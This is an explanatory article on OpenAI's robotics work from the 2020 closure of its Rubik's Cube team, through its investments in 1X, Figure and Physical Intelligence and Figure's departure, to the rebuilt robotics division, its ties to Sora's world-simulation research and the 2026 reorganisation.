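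What the robotics staff did next fits Zaremba's explanation better, because a large part of the team ended up working on code, a field with abundant data. Fifteen people signed the Alice and Bob paper. Six of them, including Zaremba, were also among the 58 who signed *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the July paper on Codex. This first Codex was a model that wrote computer programs, and OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent. VentureBeat describes the model as a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on billions of lines of public code. By August 2021, Zaremba was head of OpenAI's language and code generation teams. The author lists do not show where the other nine people went, or exactly when the six changed projects.

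Code had a second advantage over robotics. As Zaremba pointed out to Fridman, a computer can run a program and check the result. A model can therefore practice on as many programs as the company can afford to run, and a program that works in the test will usually work elsewhere. The robotics team also had unlimited practice, but it had spent years getting the results to carry over to a real hand.

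VentureBeat suggested that money had played a part. Robotics was expensive, and other companies had struggled with it. Rethink Robotics had closed, Honda had retired its Asimo robot, and Google had sold Boston Dynamics to SoftBank, which was selling control of it to Hyundai. Microsoft, meanwhile, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and it exclusively licensed GPT-3 in late 2020. By mid-2021, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3.

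Nobody at OpenAI has confirmed this explanation. Bob McGrew, the company's former head of research, has since said that OpenAI never pursued robotics for commercial reasons, calling it "a demonstration of the power of machine learning" in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* (2025). The lack of revenue had not stopped the project before, so on its own it doesn't explain why OpenAI closed the team in 2020.

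The rising cost of language models explains the timing better. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, Altman recalled that by the time of GPT-3 the company realized it "needed a lot more money to keep scaling" and was heading for models that cost a billion dollars. The robots were cheap by comparison. Zaremba told Fridman that robotic arms and hands cost tens of thousands of dollars, perhaps $100,000. Computing cost more. Training for the cube occupied about 29,000 processor cores for months, which would cost roughly $7,000 a day even at one cent per core per hour. The project also occupied skilled researchers whom OpenAI could use on language models. Zaremba's remark about "cheaper IQ points" was also about cost, so his explanation is closer to VentureBeat's than it first appears.

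### The argument over simulation

Roboticists were already arguing about whether simulation could replace real data, and twelve researchers debated it publicly at a workshop a few months before OpenAI's decision. In one debate, Ken Goldberg of Berkeley and Peter Welinder of OpenAI opposed the motion that transferring skills from simulation to reality was "a waste of time and money". The organizers had assigned the positions, according to *Perspectives on Sim2Real Transfer for Robotics* (Höfer, Bekris et al., 2020), so the speakers weren't necessarily giving their own opinions.

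The supporters of the motion used the Rubik's Cube project as evidence. They estimated that the simulation alone cost several thousand dollars, which is surely too low, and noted that the policy had needed more than a year of development to work on the real hand. Goldberg and Welinder's side replied that this was the first attempt at such a complex problem and that the cost would fall. The supporters also argued that real data could be cheap and more varied, for example if researchers rented apartments and let robots explore them. By the end, all four speakers agreed that simulation alone was not enough and that getting a policy to work on a real robot still took a lot of manual tuning.

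The news of the closure revived the argument over using physical robots for reinforcement learning. On 23 July 2021 VentureBeat quoted Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, who thought physical robots were poorly suited to it because they break, run slowly and need frequent recalibration, while reinforcement learning requires huge numbers of attempts. "In my humble opinion, the future belongs to simulations," he wrote. Gideon Kowadlo, cofounder of the research group Cerenaut, argued that simulation would always offer more data than the real world, and that researchers could control it and include rare conditions.

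VentureBeat ended by recalling a 2017 claim by OpenAI's researchers that general-purpose robots could learn entirely in simulation, with a little calibration in the real world, and concluded that this increasingly appeared to be true. But by then OpenAI had tested the idea for three years and given up on robotics. Togelius and Kowadlo were right about the number of attempts, but OpenAI already had plenty of those. Zaremba lacked variety, and a simulator has only as much of it as people build in.

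OpenAI had trained its policies in simulation, so the closure is weak evidence about what a fleet of real robots could do. *Bye Bye Bots*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, missed this when it took the closure as a sign that "even a fleet of robots" could not generate enough data.

Oliver Brock raised a different objection in a comment under Oitzman's 2021 article. He linked to videos of a robot hand that he said could handle objects in a similar way "without learning, without data". If he was right, a skillful hand could be built despite a shortage of data. But OpenAI wanted a method that would also work on other tasks. Zaremba told Fridman that the team had picked the cube because they thought nobody could write a program for it by hand.

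Ted Xiao of Google's robotics division told VentureBeat that OpenAI could work on language and code for now and apply the resulting systems to robots later. People often steer robots with hand-held controllers, so a general AI system that understood video games and camera images might quickly learn to steer a robot too. GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboLab-120 in 2026 support this prediction, at least in simulation.

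### What OpenAI's leaders said later

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the closure in a 2023 interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, saying there had been "no path to data" at the time. Even a hundred robots would have been "a giant operation", he said, but would not have produced much data. Running day and night, they would have gathered 100 years of experience in a year, while the cube policy had needed 13,000 years in simulation.

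Altman put more of the blame on the equipment. "We started robots too early," he told Bill Gates on a podcast in January 2024, as quoted in MSPoweruser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*. He said the work had been "hard for the wrong reasons". *Will ChatGPT-maker OpenAI build robots?* (Dixit, 2024) lists poor simulators and broken tendons among those reasons. Altman thought OpenAI had to master intelligence before giving it a body.

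The tendon problems were real, but Altman's claim that OpenAI had "always planned to come back" to robotics is harder to confirm. Zaremba said in 2021 what he would do if he ran a robotics company, but neither he nor the spokesperson mentioned a plan for OpenAI to return.

McGrew's account in 2025 supports Zaremba's bet on pretraining. He said OpenAI had spent years teaching a robot to handle a Rubik's Cube, while companies such as Physical Intelligence could now teach robots a range of jobs in months, including folding laundry and packing egg crates. He credited language models, which let people describe a task to a robot in words, and the networks that came with them, which were good at interpreting images. Both came out of research on general AI models, which robotics companies could then build on.

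### The conditions for a return

The reasons for closing the team imply what would have to change before OpenAI tried again, and Zaremba described much of this in 2021. He told Biewald that if he were starting a robotics company, he would first look for a task with a large market and fairly simple movements. He would then hire many people to operate robots remotely, record a million examples and train a model to imitate them. He thought researchers neglected this simpler method because they were so excited about reinforcement learning.

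Zaremba told Fridman that he would spend about $10 million on the recordings, or $10 for each of a million examples. If each lasted a minute, they would add up to about 16,700 hours, more than 30 times the amount Figure later reported for Helix. Once the robots were at work, people would correct their mistakes, and the corrections would become more training data.

He also wanted better video models, which could give a robot common sense about the physical world before it trained on any of those recordings. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers still expected to use video models this way.

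Zaremba expected homes to be especially difficult for robots, because they would have to touch a huge variety of things, some of which change shape. He also thought the price of a robot would have to fall to about $1,000 before any household could buy one.

By 2023 Sutskever thought progress in robotics was possible, but only with a much larger commitment, from a company willing to build thousands of robots, or even hundreds of thousands. The first robots would do something slightly useful, and their data would help train better models for the next. He told Patel that such a company would have to solve all the physical and logistical problems of running them, which was "not the same as software at all."

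## Working through other companies' robots, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's next robotics work used other companies' machines. Between March 2023 and November 2024 it invested in three startups, 1X, Figure and Physical Intelligence, and the first two also used its models. The startups paid for the robots and the people who ran them, so OpenAI avoided the "giant operation" that Sutskever had described. Figure, its closest partner of the three, ended the partnership in February 2025. By then OpenAI's staff had begun to discuss building a humanoid themselves.

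### 1X and Physical Intelligence

1X started in Norway in 2014 as Halodi Robotics. Its early robot, EVE, had two arms on a wheeled base and began working in factories in 2022. In March 2023 the company raised $23.5 million, according to 凤凰网's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026). The OpenAI Startup Fund led the round, and Tiger Global and a group of Norwegian investors joined it. OpenAI managed the fund, but its money came from Microsoft and other outside investors, so the deal cost OpenAI itself very little.

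The whole investment round came to less than 0.2% of Microsoft's roughly $13 billion commitment to OpenAI, so *Altman vs. Musk* (Meyer, 2023) was premature in presenting the investment as a step onto Tesla's "robot turf".

1X raised another $100 million in January 2024, in a round led by EQT Ventures. Sacra's *1X Technologies*, a profile by an investment research company, lists OpenAI's fund among the participants. 华尔街见闻's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道* (2026) mentions the fund only in connection with the 2023 round, so it is unclear whether OpenAI invested again.

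There is little evidence that OpenAI supplied 1X with a model. Wodecki wrote in 2024 that EVE used a modified version of ChatGPT to process commands and respond to them. That would help a robot understand a request, but it doesn't establish what moved the arms. NEO, 1X's later humanoid for the home, runs on 1X's own model, Redwood. In January 2026, 1X introduced another model of its own, which generates a video of what should happen after an instruction and then works out the movements needed to make it happen.

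Physical Intelligence makes software for other companies' robots. Former Google researchers founded it in San Francisco with the investor Lachy Groom. *OpenAI ‘considered’ building a humanoid robot*, a TechCrunch article from December 2024, lists Physical Intelligence among OpenAI's investments. Press reports from the time named OpenAI as an investor in both of the company's 2024 funding rounds, which raised $70 million in March and $400 million in November.

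OpenAI seems to have supplied Physical Intelligence with only money. The company built its first robot model, π0, on PaliGemma, a small, freely available Google model for images and text. OpenAI was therefore buying a share in a company that already made models to control many kinds of robots, which OpenAI might have wanted to do itself.

### What each company's model did in Figure's robot

Figure, a humanoid robot maker in Sunnyvale, California, used OpenAI's models more than any other partner did. On 29 February 2024, Figure (2024) announced that it had raised $675 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion. The investors included the OpenAI Startup Fund, Microsoft, Nvidia and Jeff Bezos. Bloomberg had reported a few days earlier that OpenAI would invest $5 million, less than 1% of the total, and that it had once considered buying Figure.

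The two companies also signed an agreement to develop AI models for humanoids. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI would build specialized models for Figure's robots, probably based on its GPT language models. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president who had helped lead the Rubik's Cube project, said the partnership would "open up new possibilities for how robots can help in everyday life." The companies did not disclose the financial terms or who would own the data from the robots, which may have mattered more to OpenAI than the money.

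OpenAI and Figure showed their first joint result on 13 March 2024, in a video of the robot Figure 01 standing at a counter with an apple and some dishes. A man asked whether he could have something to eat, and the robot handed him the apple. While it picked up some trash, it explained aloud that the apple was the only food on the table. It then put a cup and a plate in a drying rack.

Corey Lynch, one of Figure's AI engineers, described on X how the system worked. Software turned the man's speech into text. OpenAI's model took in this text, images from the robot's cameras and the conversation so far, and composed a reply, which another program spoke aloud. The same model also chose which of several trained behaviors the robot should carry out. Figure's own networks then produced the movement. In symbols,

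*k* = M(*h*), and then *a* = πₖ(*o*)

Here M is OpenAI's model, *h* is the conversation, including its images, and *k* is the number of the chosen behavior. πₖ is Figure's policy for that behavior, and *o* and *a* are again the observation and the action. The policy received images ten times a second and issued 200 actions a second. Each action was a set of 24 numbers that specified wrist positions and finger angles. An even faster controller kept the body stable.

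When the man asked for food, OpenAI's model selected the apple and the behavior for handing it over, but it did not control how the robot's fingers closed around it. This division of labor let the companies present a demonstration 13 days after announcing the partnership, though they had presumably started work earlier.

OpenAI's model controlled the robot's body only by choosing from a list. Any model that could interpret images and text well enough could have made that choice, so Figure could replace OpenAI without retraining the networks that moved the hands.

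Meanwhile, OpenAI was hiring for more work of this kind. In June 2024 Wodecki reported on job listings for research engineers who would train multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to "unlock new capabilities for our partners' robots." The recruits would be among the first members of a new robotics team in San Francisco. According to the listing, the team worked with partners across the robotics industry and was building "a suite of models" for them. OpenAI wanted people with a strong research background who had also released AI applications, and it expected them to design network architectures for robotics that could contribute to the company's core models. The duties Wodecki describes are all in machine learning and none involve hardware, which OpenAI still meant to leave to other companies.

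### Why Figure left

Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced on X on 4 February 2025 that he was ending the agreement, less than a year after signing it. He said that Figure had developed its new AI entirely in-house, and promised to show within 30 days "something no one has ever seen on a humanoid". According to ForkLog, he said he was ending the agreement because AI for physical machines was not OpenAI's focus, and because a company that wants robots to work on a large scale has to develop their AI and hardware together.

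Two days later, Adcock wrote more bluntly that language models were "getting smarter yet more commoditized" and had become "the smallest piece of the puzzle", according to The Decoder's *Robotics startup Figure AI drops OpenAI* (2025). He said the harder part was designing models that could control a robot at high speed. Since Figure built all of its models itself, he called outside partnerships cumbersome and "ultimately irrelevant to our success".

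Helix, which Figure presented later that month, supports the first half of this argument, that language models had become a commodity. Its slow part, which handles images and language, is based on an openly available model with seven billion parameters. This free model did the kind of work that OpenAI's model had done in the apple video.

Helix also changed how the two parts communicate. Several times a second, the slow part sends the fast part a long list of numbers that represent the scene and the request, instead of picking a behavior from a list. The fast part turns these numbers into 200 commands a second. Figure trained both parts together, so correcting a wrong finger movement during training could also change how the slow part represented the scene. To do this with OpenAI's model, Figure would have needed access to the model's weights, which OpenAI did not normally give its customers.

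This is a good technical reason for a robot company to have its own models, but a weaker one for it to build the robot too. Physical Intelligence also trained the language and movement parts of π0 together, but it used robots from several manufacturers. Sacra's *Hardware-Coupled AI for Humanoids* treats the two companies as rival business models, one designing AI for a particular body and the other for many bodies. In favor of Figure's approach, Sacra argues that a humanoid's AI must also account for battery limits and the behavior of its actuators, which Figure makes itself. Nobody had shown by early 2025 that this gave better results, and Adcock was not a neutral judge, since he was raising money for a company that made both the robots and their models.

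OpenAI seems never to have given its own version of the split. Shao, whose article is based partly on OpenAI's answers to questions, says only that the partnership ended when Figure decided to develop its own robot AI.

There may also have been a commercial reason. On 24 December 2024, six weeks before Adcock's announcement, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's staff had discussed building a humanoid. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI has considered developing a humanoid robot* (2024) attributes this to two people with direct knowledge, and adds that it was unclear when such a robot might appear or what it would be for. Any robot maker would have had reason to worry about sharing its plans with a supplier that might become a competitor. But Adcock did not mention this in his February statements, so the connection is only a guess based on the dates.

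### The reported talks to buy 1X

OpenAI may also have tried to buy the robot maker 1X outright. The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*, published on 27 August 2026, was mainly about the Japanese investment group SoftBank's negotiations for control of 1X at a valuation of about $6 billion. According to 凤凰网's summary of the article, OpenAI had earlier held talks to acquire 1X, but they failed. The summary gives no date or price for those talks and no reason they failed.

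The evidence for this claim is weak. The claim rests on one news organization's unnamed sources, and neither company appears to have confirmed it. Reports that repeat it add no independent evidence. It is still plausible, because Bloomberg had reported a similar interest in Figure two years earlier and OpenAI has bought a hardware company before. In 2025 it paid $6.5 billion in stock for io, the device company associated with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, according to Quartz (2026).

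The price of acquiring 1X would have depended heavily on the date. Sacra reports that in September 2025 1X was seeking a valuation of at least $10 billion, more than 12 times its value in January 2024. If that multiple is based on $10 billion, 1X was worth less than about $830 million in January 2024, and buying it then could have cost OpenAI a small fraction of what it later paid for io.

The same summary says that OpenAI was "considering" a humanoid of its own and that another AI device had affected work on the project. "Considering" was already out of date, because Altman had committed OpenAI to a humanoid in TIME the day before. The Information's sources may have known about past negotiations but not about OpenAI's current plans.

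SoftBank is also a major investor in OpenAI. 华尔街见闻 puts its total commitment at $64.6 billion, for a stake of around 13%. If SoftBank completed the purchase, OpenAI and 1X would share a powerful shareholder, but 华尔街见闻 found no evidence that they were combining their technology.

### What a model supplier gains and loses

Supplying only the model is attractive because someone else pays for the robots. Humanoid.guide's *OpenAI robotics hiring expands, raising stakes for humanoids* lists motors, batteries, manufacturing failures and field repairs as burdens an investor can avoid. 1X's finances show how heavy these burdens are. In 2025 it tried to raise $1 billion and got less than half, according to 凤凰网. It took more than 10,000 orders for NEO in the first week, which would be worth over $200 million at $20,000 each, but by late August 2026 it had not delivered any robots to consumers.

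OpenAI could find that money more easily than 1X, but it is also under pressure. Quartz reported in May 2026 that the company had discussed spinning off its robotics and consumer hardware work as it prepared for a possible stock market listing. Shao cites a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion for OpenAI's most recent quarter.

A supplier can also work with many types of robot at once. Physical Intelligence trained its π0 model on seven robot set-ups. Because each type of robot needs a different number of commands, the model always produces 18 numbers, enough for a machine with two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that can rise and sink. A single six-jointed arm with a gripper uses only seven of them. Zaremba had found such variety lacking in OpenAI's first project, and a company that builds one humanoid has only one type of robot to learn from.

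The main drawback of working through other companies' robots is having less control over the data. When NEO cannot do a chore, its first customers can book a 1X employee to steer it remotely, and the recording helps 1X train later models. A robot's owner or manufacturer can collect such recordings, but a model supplier would get them only if its contract included them. Even with generous access to its side of the exchange in Figure's first system, OpenAI would have obtained conversations and images but no record of how hard the robot's fingers pressed.

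A company that supplies AI for other companies' robots also has to accept their hardware. OpenAI had learned this with Dactyl's commercial hand, which it could repair and improve but not redesign.

The company that sells the robot also controls the relationship with the customer. 1X offers NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month, and it decides what to charge, what the robot may do and whose model runs on it. Robozaps, a robot seller's blog, warns that if OpenAI kept to software, another company would take the profits and the brand recognition. The seller would benefit from more robots on the market, but Figure's departure shows that the risk is real.

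OpenAI's small stake in Physical Intelligence offers little protection against a competitor buying the company. Anthropic, a direct competitor, held talks about acquiring it in the spring of 2026, according to NeuronFeed, which cites The Information. Physical Intelligence's chief executive denied the rumors of a deal to his staff. If the deal had gone through, OpenAI would have helped finance a competitor's robotics division.

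OpenAI has said little about which of these considerations led it to build its own robots. Altman has explained why he wants a human shape and why he thinks the brain matters most, but neither requires OpenAI to make the body itself. Commentators most often mention data as the reason. Mossalgue and humanoid.guide both discuss it as an advantage of owning the hardware, and humanoid.guide also infers from the job listings that OpenAI wants direct experience of collecting data and keeping robots reliable outside demonstrations. eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* also draws on the hiring to conclude that OpenAI "appears ready to bring more of the work under its own roof."

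In 2023, Sutskever said that progress would take a company willing to build thousands of robots, which was the closest anyone inside OpenAI came to stating the data argument. He was talking about the field in general, and he left OpenAI the following year. Adcock said outright that AI and hardware belong together, but he was explaining why Figure left OpenAI. The same reasoning may also have persuaded OpenAI, though nobody there has said so.

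Since then, the technical case for supplying only the model has become stronger. In 2024 OpenAI's model could choose a behavior for Figure 01 but needed Figure's networks to carry it out. By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra could control simulated robots directly, and better than specialized policies. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao he thought OpenAI now saw robotics as "no longer a special problem", and more as one application of general intelligence among others. If that is right, OpenAI could offer the same model to every robot maker that wanted it, including those with no AI of their own. It would still need a robot to test the model outside a simulator, but it could buy one.

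## How the new robotics team was formed and who runs it

OpenAI began hiring researchers for its second robotics team in the spring of 2024, when it still planned to leave the robot hardware to its partners. It began hiring hardware engineers in January 2025. By March 2026, Aditya Ramesh, a researcher best known for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, led the whole division. In November, OpenAI divided the staff between two larger parts of the company.

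### Researchers first, then hardware engineers

Forbes broke the news of the new team on 30 May 2024, and OpenAI confirmed it in a statement, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI relaunches robotics unit four years after shutting it down* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly rebuilding its robotics division*, which also draws on Forbes, says the team was about two months old, so it started around the time of the demonstration in which Figure 01 handed over an apple. Several members of the first team still worked at OpenAI, which SiliconANGLE wrote could make the return easier, but it is unclear how many joined the new team.

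The 2024 job listing was for someone to train models for partners' robots. Oitzman quotes "collecting robotics data" as one of the duties, so OpenAI wanted such data from the start, even though other companies owned the robots.

In November 2024 OpenAI hired Caitlin Kalinowski from Meta, where she had built the Orion augmented-reality headset. Her first task was to work on robotics and related partnerships, according to humanoid.guide, which cites CNBC. In January 2025 she announced on X that OpenAI was hiring for its first robotics hardware jobs. VentureBeat lists three of them: an electrical engineer to help design the robots' sensors, a mechanical engineer to work on gears, motors and linkages, and a program manager to run the logistics of a laboratory where contract workers gathered data.

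Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI the following month. By then Kalinowski had publicly advertised the jobs, so Adcock could have learned of OpenAI's hardware plans without unnamed sources. That makes the commercial explanation for the split somewhat more plausible, though it is still a guess.

The two stages also explain why sources disagree about the team's age. Shao dates the rebuilding to 2024, and The Decoder dates it to January 2025. 宋 says the team was 166 days old when OpenAI dissolved it, counting from the end of May 2026, when Altman announced "OpenAI Robotics" and 19 open positions. Counted from its actual start, the team was more than two and a half years old by then.

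### The researchers hired in 2025

In September 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI was hiring people with experience in humanoid robots. The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* recounts the report and names one of them, Chengshu Li of Stanford, who had worked on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing systems) for humanoid household robots. The job listings at the time mentioned teleoperation, simulation, sensing and prototyping.

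The Decoder thought the project would probably focus on humanoid robots, but noted that nobody had confirmed this. Altman confirmed it 11 months later. The evidence for the guess was thin, though, because someone who knows how to test robots on household chores is just as useful to a company building a wheeled robot with two arms.

OpenAI was also starting again in simulation, the first team's specialty. In a mid-2025 listing, *Simulation Lead, Robotics*, the company offered $380,000 to $460,000 a year, plus shares, to the "founding member" of a simulation team. The recruit would build software for testing robots and for trying out different body shapes before anyone made them, so the company evidently had not settled on a body. OpenAI's *Physics Simulation Engineer, Robotics*, a listing that has since closed, has the same text, including "founding member", under a less senior title. The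 two listings may well have been for a single job, so counting listings could overstate the team's size.

### Kalinowski's resignation

Kalinowski announced her resignation on 7 March 2026, citing OpenAI's agreement to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified cloud networks. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). She also thought the announcement was rushed and its guardrails undefined, according to TechBriefly (2026).

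OpenAI maintained that the contract ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* points out that OpenAI had also accepted the phrase "all lawful use", which leaves room for interpretation. Kalinowski publicly objected to the contract and to how OpenAI reached it. She did not criticize the robots, the budget or the schedule, so her departure is weak evidence of trouble in the robotics project.

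News organizations disagreed about what her job had been. Reuters called her head of robotics and consumer hardware. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) described her as a member of technical staff, a title OpenAI gives to both junior and senior employees. Oreskovic (2026) wrote in Fortune's technology newsletter that she had led the hardware and robotics operations teams.

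On 9 March OpenAI issued a correction, which The Decoder printed in full. The company said Kalinowski had been responsible for hardware and operations within the Robotics Division, and had not been a researcher or led robotics engineering. Ramesh led the division, and Peter Welinder headed a separate division for consumer hardware. OpenAI had an interest in making the loss look smaller, but its account agrees with Oreskovic's and is the most specific one available.

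The correction also showed that a specialist in generating images ran robotics, while Welinder, who had helped lead the Rubik's Cube project, ran consumer devices. TechBriefly reports that OpenAI had no plans to replace Kalinowski. It is unclear who took over her duties, although the company kept advertising for hardware engineers.

### From generated video to robots

In the summer of 2026, The Decoder reported, citing Altman, that the robotics team had grown out of a world simulation research program that Ramesh led. This would help explain Ramesh's appointment. The Decoder added that the program had also absorbed the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Altman's own post did not go that far, but OpenAI had said something similar in March.

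On 24 March OpenAI announced that it would shut down the Sora app. A spokesperson said the research team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics", according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A day later, Heath's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) described the same move and called the robotics work longer-term. That spring Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the Sora research program would go on "in the context of robotics".

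The robotics division grew only partly out of Sora. OpenAI had been hiring robotics researchers since 2024 and hardware engineers since January 2025, more than a year before the Sora team changed direction. Ramesh was already running the division two weeks before the Sora app's closure. Most likely, the division's leader and main research idea came from the world-simulation program, and its engineers came from elsewhere. OpenAI has not published the date of Ramesh's appointment or the number of people who moved from Sora.

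### How a video model could help a robot plan

The research idea is that a video generator has to learn how the world behaves. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with Bill Peebles, then head of the Sora team, and two colleagues, presents the model as an internal simulator of the world. Sora divides a video into small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a few frames, and learns which blocks go together. If the training videos show thousands of cups sliding off tables, the model makes fewer errors when the cups it generates fall too, so it can learn this without anyone writing down the law of gravity.

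A robot could use such a model to try out a movement before making it. Suppose a model W takes in the present camera image *o* and a possible action *a*₁, and predicts the next image. The program then feeds that prediction back in with the next action:

*ô*₁ = W(*o*, *a*₁), *ô*₂ = W(*ô*₁, *a*₂), and so on

The hats mark images that the model has predicted. For a robot reaching for a cup, a planner might generate one short video of the hand coming from the left and another of it coming from above. In the first video the forearm knocks over a glass, so the planner chooses the second movement. The robot carries out the first half-second of that movement, takes a new picture and plans again, which keeps small prediction errors from adding up.

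Sora itself was built to follow written descriptions, which contain no motor commands. One solution is to train it further on recordings from robots, so that it learns what each command does. Another is to have it generate a video of the hand lifting the cup, and to train a second network, G, to work out the action that leads from one image to the next:

*a* = G(*o*, *ô*₁)

1X's model from January 2026 works in this second way. This partly gets around the shortage of robot data, because the video model can learn from ordinary footage without recorded commands, and only G needs recordings from a robot. G's task is also much easier, since it only has to account for the difference between two neighboring frames.

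But a generated video, like any other, does not show how hard the fingers press. It can also look convincing and be physically wrong.

Generating video also takes a lot of computation. To compare 50 possible three-second movements at ten images a second, the model has to generate 1,500 images before the arm moves. Heath says OpenAI closed the Sora app because video generation used so many graphics processors. Engineers can reduce the computation through distillation, in which they train a smaller, faster network to reproduce the large model's choices and run only the small one on the robot.

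OpenAI also wanted to use these models to replace part of the conventional simulator. It wanted the person hired through its *Simulation Lead, Robotics* listing to use "world foundation models" to narrow the gap between simulation and reality and to find rare failures without running a robot. A model that had learned from real footage might reproduce effects that nobody had thought to program. The listing dates from mid-2025, so OpenAI was connecting world models with robotics well before it closed the app.

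### Why the video approach lost its place

In the same interview, Brockman explained why OpenAI could not keep developing Sora as a product. He called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series. GPT models produce an answer one piece at a time, while Sora, a diffusion model, gradually refines random noise into a video. Improvements to one type do not automatically carry over to the other, so OpenAI would have had to fund two lines of research while short of computing power even for its main products. He contrasted Sora with ChatGPT's image generator, which OpenAI kept because it ran on the GPT architecture.

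When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on one branch, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes". He made an exception for robotics, the one application for which OpenAI would still fund development of the second branch.

The exception did not last the year. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra proved able to control robots directly, and 宋 reports that OpenAI skipped distilling its video model. By Brockman's own reasoning, that removed the case for a separate branch, because the GPT series was going to improve anyway. OpenAI has not said whether any former Sora staff still work on video prediction for robots.

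### How OpenAI described the team to applicants

OpenAI has regularly described the robotics team only in job listings. The listings went from referring to "our partners' robots" in 2024 to referring to OpenAI's own robots, but the change was less orderly than a chronological list of the phrases makes it look.

By January 2025 the team was "focused on unlocking general-purpose robotics", and the description VentureBeat quotes no longer mentioned the partners. In mid-2025 OpenAI told applicants for the simulation job that its mission was to "expand the capabilities of foundational models", meaning large models trained on broad data. Those capabilities ranged from planning movements to speaking with emotion, which makes robotics sound like an extension of ChatGPT.

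A new version appeared by June 2026. OpenAI's *Firmware Lead, Robotics* advertises for someone to lead development of firmware, the low-level software that operates a device's motors and sensors. It attributes the team's progress to "co-design between robotics hardware and ML research". It lists supporting the skilled workers who build OpenAI's infrastructure as the first use, and a personal robot for everyone as a distant goal.

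Co-design means the people choosing the parts and the people training the models adapt to each other's needs. For example, a team that designed its own fingertip could pick a touch sensor that its simulator could reproduce, unlike the ones in Dactyl's hand. Adcock had made a similar argument when he took Figure's AI work away from OpenAI.

Kalinowski was advertising for someone to design gears and motors a year and a half before the word "co-design" appeared in the June 2026 listing. Her advertisement is better evidence of when OpenAI's hardware work began than the later change in wording, which might suggest that the company moved from models to hardware that June. In July, the same San Francisco team's listing for a *Simulation Realism Engineer* still used the January 2025 wording and included a promise to explore "a broad range of robotic form factors". Perhaps the company wrote one text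 for hardware engineers and another for simulation specialists, or perhaps nobody updated the older one.

### The spin-out that Altman considered

Late in 2025, before Kalinowski resigned and Sora closed, Altman discussed turning robotics and consumer hardware into two separate companies. The Wall Street Journal reported the talks on 4 May 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to MT Newswires' *OpenAI Discussed Spinoff of Robotics, Consumer-Hardware Divisions* (2026). OpenAI had already rejected the plan by then, and Ben's Bites' *Sam Altman discussed spinning out OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware divisions* adds that no discussions were active in May.

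The model was Alphabet, which owns Google and more experimental companies such as the driverless car company Waymo. Separate firms could have raised money from outside investors and worked more independently. According to City AM's *OpenAI listing plans hit as Altman scraps robotics spin-off idea*, the new businesses would have grown without weighing on OpenAI's accounts as it prepared for a stock market listing at up to $1 trillion.

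Accounting rules made it difficult for OpenAI to control a partly owned robotics company without reporting that company's losses in full. A parent company generally has to include the full results of any business it controls in its own accounts, even if outsiders own part of it. If OpenAI had kept 70% of a robotics company that lost $1 billion in a year, its consolidated accounts would have shown the entire loss before assigning $300 million of it to the other shareholders. Outside investors would still have provided money, but OpenAI's accounts would have looked much the same. To keep the losses off its books, OpenAI would have had to give up control of the company, including the power to decide how the robots used its models.

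Because the robotics team stayed inside OpenAI, it kept direct access to the company's models but had to compete with ChatGPT and Codex for money and computing power. Shao reports that Altman was telling the company to abandon its "side quests" at the time.

### Why robotics survived the cuts

Altman explained those cuts on *Invest Like the Best* on 28 July 2026. According to the transcript published by 龙, he blamed himself for letting OpenAI do too many things. At the beginning of 2025, the company had feared that its income would not grow fast enough to pay for the computing power it had ordered. It started consumer apps and media projects partly to earn money from that computing power. Then demand for AI models grew faster than expected, and the side projects were using capacity that OpenAI could have sold.

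He then listed what remained. OpenAI had to train good models, obtain chips and systems to run them on, and find land, electricity and buildings for the data centers. Eventually, or perhaps quite soon, it had to make robots that would automate all this and keep lowering the cost. This made robotics a core activity, but in a supporting role, as a way to make computing power cheaper. Only a month later, Altman committed OpenAI to building a humanoid, though a humanoid that tidies someone's kitchen does not obviously belong on this list.

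He also named complex physical tasks as one of the few things still separating OpenAI's models from AGI. OpenAI had dropped robotics in 2020 because it expected to reach AGI faster without it. Six years later, its other work had advanced so far that physical skills had become one of the main gaps.

### Who is in charge after November 2026

In November, OpenAI confirmed to Shao that the stand-alone team had ended. The robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams joined the Applied organization, which reports to Brockman. OpenAI has not said whether Ramesh still directs the robotics research day to day, and it has not named a head of the humanoid project.

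The success of GPT-6 Astra is a good reason for moving the researchers. If the best robot policy is a version of the company's main model, the people working on it should be in the same group as the people who train that model. Astra's success explains the hardware engineers' move less well, since a better model does not change who should design gearboxes. Shao mentions the pressure on OpenAI to cut costs and show investors a few core products, and folding a small hardware group into a larger organization would be consistent with that pressure.

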